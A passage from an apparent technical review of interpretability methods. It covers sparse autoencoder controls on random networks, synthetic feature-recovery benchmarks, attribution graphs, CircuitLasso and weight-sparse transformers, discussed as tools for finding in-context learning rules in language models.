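An SAE can find latents wherever activations contain regular patterns, even if the network doesn't use those patterns. This matters for the claims about Gemma and Llama because text has many regularities of its own. A latent that rises and falls with the TD error might be part of a learning algorithm, or it might just reflect the numbers in the prompt. To find out how often SAEs find patterns the network doesn't use, researchers have trained them on untrained networks, and on artificial data and specially built networks for which they know what the SAE should find.

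### SAEs on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on scrambled copies of them. They compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- a copy with random weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each original matrix
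- a similar copy that keeps the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for individual tokens
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of every token, so that the same word never enters the network in the same form twice

The version with fresh random vectors is a negative control, because its latents should have no consistent meaning.

To score a latent, a language model reads passages that activate it and writes a description. The model then reads other passages with some tokens marked and judges from the description whether the latent is active on those tokens. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each SAE.

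The scores for random networks largely overlapped with those for trained ones, especially in the larger models, while the negative control stayed near chance. Some of the latents that they list for the largest model show how this can happen:

| Version | Layer | What activates the latent | Token entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 16 | Numbers used as identifiers | 0.414 | 0.957 |
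| Trained | 28 | Mentions of Procter & Gamble | 0.423 | 0.713 |
| Random, trained embeddings | 16 | The word "record" | 0.001 | 0.969 |
| Random, trained embeddings | 28 | The symbol "&" | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Negative control | 16 | No clear pattern | 0.549 | 0.485 |

A latent that fires on a single symbol is easy to describe, so it scores perfectly. All five sample passages for the Procter & Gamble latent are about that company, but it scores much lower because the language model described it as responding to word fragments. A low score can therefore reflect a bad description of a clear latent.

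Token entropy measures how widely a latent's activation is spread over different tokens. It did differ between the networks, rising with depth in trained ones and staying low in random ones. Trained networks also had some latents that responded to many different tokens but were still easy to describe, as one would expect of latents for more abstract concepts.

Sparse autoencoders find describable latents in random networks partly because these networks preserve patterns in their input. The word "record" always enters as the same vector, and random layers turn it into another vector that is still recognizable. More generally, suppose an activation combines a few feature directions, $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying $x$ by any matrix $W$ gives $(WD)z$, which combines the same few features along new directions. In toy experiments, random MLP layers even made some data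 look sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores fail to show SAEs finding more in trained networks than in random ones, not that there is nothing more to find. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in one-layer models. Heap and colleagues also mention earlier work on chess, in which SAEs found considerably more structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that text is unusual because its meaningful units, such as rare words, are already sparse, while a useful chess concept needn't be. They recommend routinely running the same measurements on randomized networks and developing measures of how abstract a latent is.

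### Applying the control to a learning latent

Nobody seems to have run this control on a latent that is supposed to belong to a learning algorithm. For the TD-error latent in Llama, it could work like this:

1. Randomize Llama's weights, but keep the trained embeddings.
2. Feed this network the game logs that the real Llama produced, since a random network can't play.
3. Train new SAEs on its activations, with the same settings and the same 18,000 prompts.
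4. Search as many latents in as many blocks as in the original study, and record the highest correlation with the TD error.

The last step matters because the best of many thousands of latents will correlate somewhat with almost anything. A random network might do quite well because its attention heads still mix earlier tokens into the vector at "pick". That vector could contain traces of the latest points, which can correlate strongly with the TD error. If the random network's best latent reached a correlation of 0.5, the 0.58 in Llama would be weak evidence of learning. If it reached only 0.1, we could conclude that training had produced the signal, but not that the signal is a TD error rather than something similar.

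The control would be just as useful for Gemma. Gemma's country-to-capital detector doesn't need a country nearby, and trained embeddings may already place the names of capitals close together, so a random network that kept the embeddings might have a latent much like it. The random network is much less likely to have a latent for opposites, because detecting them depends on comparing two words.

A random network cannot serve as a control for intervention experiments, because it has no task performance for an intervention to reduce. These experiments need a different control, such as removing other latents that are equally active.

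### Benchmarks with known features

Researchers can check directly whether an SAE finds the right features when they make the activations themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated vectors with 100 entries from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 features active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, settings that nobody could know in advance for a real model.

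When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, a popular design, captured about 67% of the variation in the vectors but found only 3 of the 3,200 features. A feature counted as found if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, where 1 means the same direction. Two other designs did about as badly, while the TopK SAE found 99.9% of the features. In a more realistic test, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs captured 71% of the variation in that test, but TopK found 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

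This is a hard test, since 3,200 directions in a space of 100 dimensions overlap heavily. Heap and colleagues ran an easier one, with 512 features in 256 dimensions, and found that SAEs recovered the features almost perfectly, given enough latents and the right penalty. Real models may fall anywhere between these cases. The bias towards common features is especially concerning for in-context learning, because a variable that stores one kind of task may be active in very few texts. Training the SAE on prompts for that task, as Demircan and colleagues did, makes the variable common, but the resulting latents may only apply to that task.

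*Sparse Transformer* tests SAEs on a five-layer language model trained on children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, of which exactly eight can fire at once, so its output is a sum of a few fixed directions. An SAE with 8,192 latents, eight of them active at once, could in principle reproduce these directions exactly. But the closest SAE latent had an average cosine similarity of only 0.465 with the true direction, compared with 0.709 for a transcoder. The transcoder may have benefited from having the same form as the layer, but it still did better when the researchers changed how many of its latents could fire.

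The same network offers some support for the idea behind SAEs. The researchers trained an ordinary MLP layer with an eighth as many neurons to imitate a sparse one. It took about 150 sparse neurons to account for 80% of what a typical ordinary neuron responded to. Superposition therefore seems to occur in this model, even though the SAE undid it poorly. Korznikov and two co-authors worked on both benchmarks, so replications by other groups would be useful.

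Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B by preventing parts of them from learning. Some had fixed random directions in the decoder, some had a fixed random encoder, and some could move their directions only slightly from a random start. These constrained SAEs scored almost as well as ordinary ones:

| Measure | Constrained SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
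|---|---|---|
| Share of variation captured | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting concepts from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The SAEs with slightly movable directions are less random than they sound, because a direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a direction that training favours in a space with thousands of dimensions. Even so, high scores on these measures don't prove that an SAE has found the model's own features. A constrained SAE would also be a useful control for Llama. If its best latent matched the TD error as well as the ordinary SAE's best latent does, the error signal would be present in the activations, but the ordinary SAE's freely trained directions would not have helped to isolate it.

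### Four common failures

Feature splitting occurs when an SAE divides one concept among several narrower latents, as with Gemma's separate detector for journalism in the profession task.

Absorption leaves gaps in a general latent. Suppose a model represents "capital city" along (1, 0) and "Paris" along (0, 1), so the activation at the word "Paris" is (1, 1). An SAE could describe it with two latents at strength 1, for a total activity of 2. But a single latent pointing halfway between the two directions gives the same vector at strength 1.41, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The SAE may therefore learn a "Paris" latent that includes the fact that Paris is a capital, and the "capital city" latent will not activate on Paris. A researcher using that latent to detect the country-to-capital task would miss some examples for no obvious reason.

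The latents an SAE learns also depend on how many latents it has. In the easier artificial test, SAEs recovered the 512 features only if they had enough latents. Nobody knows how many features a real language model has, so researchers can't tell whether a given SAE has too few latents. Korznikov and colleagues cite evidence that the random starting point of training matters too. Looking for a learning variable in several SAEs of different sizes is therefore safer than relying on one.

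The fourth failure is reconstruction error. The ordinary SAEs in the table above captured 85% of the variation, so their latents missed the other 15%. A search through the latents can't find a variable stored in that 15%.

### The case for SAEs as discovery tools

Korznikov and colleagues also point to disappointing results on practical tasks, including 2025 work by Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind in which ordinary linear probes detected harmful requests better than classifiers built on SAE latents. This is a serious problem for using SAEs as detectors. But the researchers already knew which concept they wanted and had labelled examples of it, the conditions that best suit a probe.

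SAEs are easier to justify when nobody knows what to look for. Kharlapenko and colleagues came across Gemma's detectors while tracing what activated the executors, and a probe could have found them only if someone had thought to train it. Some false leads are acceptable in this kind of search if later experiments rule them out. The random-network results therefore weaken the case for this use much less than they weaken the claim that a describable latent is a real part of the computation.

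In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) report using SAE latents to reduce a classifier's reliance on gender. They trained the classifier on Gemma 2 2B's activations to predict professions from biographies, using data in which gender was a misleading clue. On balanced data, it was 69.6% accurate overall and 4.1% accurate for the worst-affected group. They then looked through the most influential SAE latents, set those related to gender to zero, and retrained the classifier. Accuracy rose to 95.1% overall and 92.9% for the worst-affected group, compared with 90.1% and 86.8% for a concept-based method without this step. The latents let people inspect what the classifier relied on, although the researchers already knew that gender was the problem.

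### Why learning algorithms are harder to find

Most SAE evaluations treat a latent as either on or off. The interpretability test described above, for example, contrasts tokens where a latent is active with tokens where it is zero. But a learner often stores a quantity, such as a slope, and its update rule changes that quantity by a definite amount. A latent can hold a graded value, but the test could give the same score to a latent that tripled when the slope tripled and one that varied at random. To tell them apart, researchers would have to compare the latent's value after each example with the quantity that the proposed rule predicts.

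A learner may also store the same quantity along a different direction in each context, which could be one reason probes for coefficients failed across TabPFN's tables. An SAE's directions are fixed, so before relying on them, researchers could check whether a direction found in one set of contexts represents the same quantity in others.

The update itself also poses a problem because it runs through attention between positions. SAEs and transcoders do not explain why a head attended to one example more than another, and in several of the cases above, much of the learning rule seems to be in those attention weights.

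### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), go further towards explaining the steps. The method replaces a model's MLP layers with transcoder latents that can write to several later layers, and holds the attention patterns fixed at their values on one prompt. With attention fixed, each latent's direct effect on a later one is its activation multiplied by a weight. If a latent for "cold as the opposite of hot" is active at 2 and the weight is 0.5, it contributes 1 to the input of a later latent for giving opposites. The graph shows the strong contributions that lead to the answer.

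For in-context learning, the fixed attention is a big limitation. If the weight of 0.5 depends on a head giving this example 40% of its attention, the graph includes the effect of that 40% but doesn't explain how the head computed it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) note this gap in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They add that the general connections between latents are noisy, so researchers need to compute a separate graph for each prompt. A learning rule, however, has to hold for all prompts. Gao and colleagues credit later work by Kamath and colleagues with progress on attention patterns, but say that the resulting circuits are usually still complicated because the computation is spread across several heads.

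No one seems to have used a published attribution graph to recover a rule for learning a new task. Researchers could still make graphs for the same prompt with one, two and three examples, and compare how much each example contributes.

### Learning circuits by regression

Most methods for finding circuits among latents, including the sparse feature circuits used on Gemma, estimate the effect of changing each component. This becomes expensive with tens of thousands of latents per layer. Yin and colleagues avoid the interventions with a method called CircuitLasso. They run the model on many texts, record the latents, and fit each later latent as a weighted sum of a few earlier ones:

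$$\min_A\; \lVert Z_j - A^\top Z_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert A \rVert_1$$

Here $Z_i$ and $Z_j$ hold the latents at an earlier and a later place in the network, and $A$ holds the connections. As in an SAE, the penalty pushes most entries to zero.

CircuitLasso was first tested without SAEs, on 17 small transformers with known circuits. On average, its circuits differed from the true ones by 3.16 connections, compared with 2.98 for the best intervention-based method, and it took 16 seconds instead of 49. About four in five of its errors were missing connections, so its failure to find a connection is weak evidence that none exists. The speedup was larger on SAE latents. Selecting latents for the profession task on Gemma 2 9B took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for an earlier intervention-based method.

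The weakness is that correlated latents needn't affect each other. In GPT-2 small, CircuitLasso traced the idea of "-self", as in "himself", through five layers, which makes sense. But it also made what Yin and colleagues identify as a spurious connection between a "-self" latent and one for hunger and thirst, probably because the two ideas often occurred in the same sentences.

Few-shot prompts would make such errors very likely. Suppose the detector for opposites has an activation of 2 and the executor 6 in prompts about opposites, and both have 0 in all other prompts. The regression will give a connection of 3 between them, whether the detector activates the executor or some earlier latent activates both. Varying the number and quality of the examples would help, but distinguishing these two cases would still require an intervention. The regression also doesn't include the positions of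 the examples, so it can't show what each one contributed.

Yin and colleagues don't test CircuitLasso on in-context learning. The method would probably be most useful for narrowing down a large set of latents before slower experiments.

### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed the network rather than the tool. They trained models to predict Python code, and after each training step they kept the largest entries of every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron connects to very few others.

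For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers then searched for the smallest circuit that still did the task well, replacing everything else with its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact badly impaired performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

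One circuit uses nine connections to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An MLP layer contains one neuron that activates on any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output, which determines the closing mark.

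Another circuit decides whether to end a Python list with one closing bracket or two. It works as follows:

1. Each opening bracket produces a signal at its own position.
2. An attention head that attends equally to all earlier tokens averages this signal. The result represents how deeply the list is nested.
3. A later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. If so, the model predicts two closing brackets.

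An average is a poor way to count, because it falls as the text gets longer. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets has an average of 0.2 and a flat list with one has 0.1, so the circuit gets both right. After 20 tokens, the nested list's average has fallen to 0.1, and the model should wrongly close it with one bracket. Gao and colleagues call this context dilution. When they tested the full model, it did fail on long nested lists, and it failed more as the average fell. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. An extra opening bracket in a comment also caused the sparse model to make mistakes on flat lists, because it raised their average.

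An extracted learning rule should make this kind of prediction possible. The circuit stores a continuous quantity and updates it through attention, and the researchers could read both from the weights. However, the model doesn't learn this task in context, because training had already fixed the meaning of the brackets.

A third circuit comes closer to in-context learning. The code sets a variable called `current` to either an empty set or an empty string, and the model must later continue with the operation that suits that type. One head copies the variable's name to the token where the variable was given its value. When the name appears again, a later head finds that copy and retrieves the type. Induction heads store and look up repeated text in much the same way. The model gets the variable's type from its input, but it learned in training which operation goes with each type. Gao and colleagues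 were less sure of this circuit, which they worked out partly by inspecting its connections.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues haven't managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they don't expect the approach to work for the most capable models. Even in small models, some concepts are spread over several components.

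The researchers are also trying to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They train a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. A bridge is much like an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations, so the latents are part of a model's computation. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one and passed the change through the bridge. This made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second test, on whether a line should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both tests used a four-layer dense model, so the results are early.

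None of the 20 tasks requires a model to infer a new rule from examples, and there doesn't seem to be a published weight-sparse model trained on such prompts. The small regression and classification transformers would be a good place to start, because the extra computation would be manageable and researchers know which rules to compare. Unlike Lutz and colleagues, researchers could read the weights without having to know the task's symmetries in advance. The sparse network might learn a different rule from an ordinary one, as with the Discrete Transformer, but a bridge between the two networks would let researchers check.
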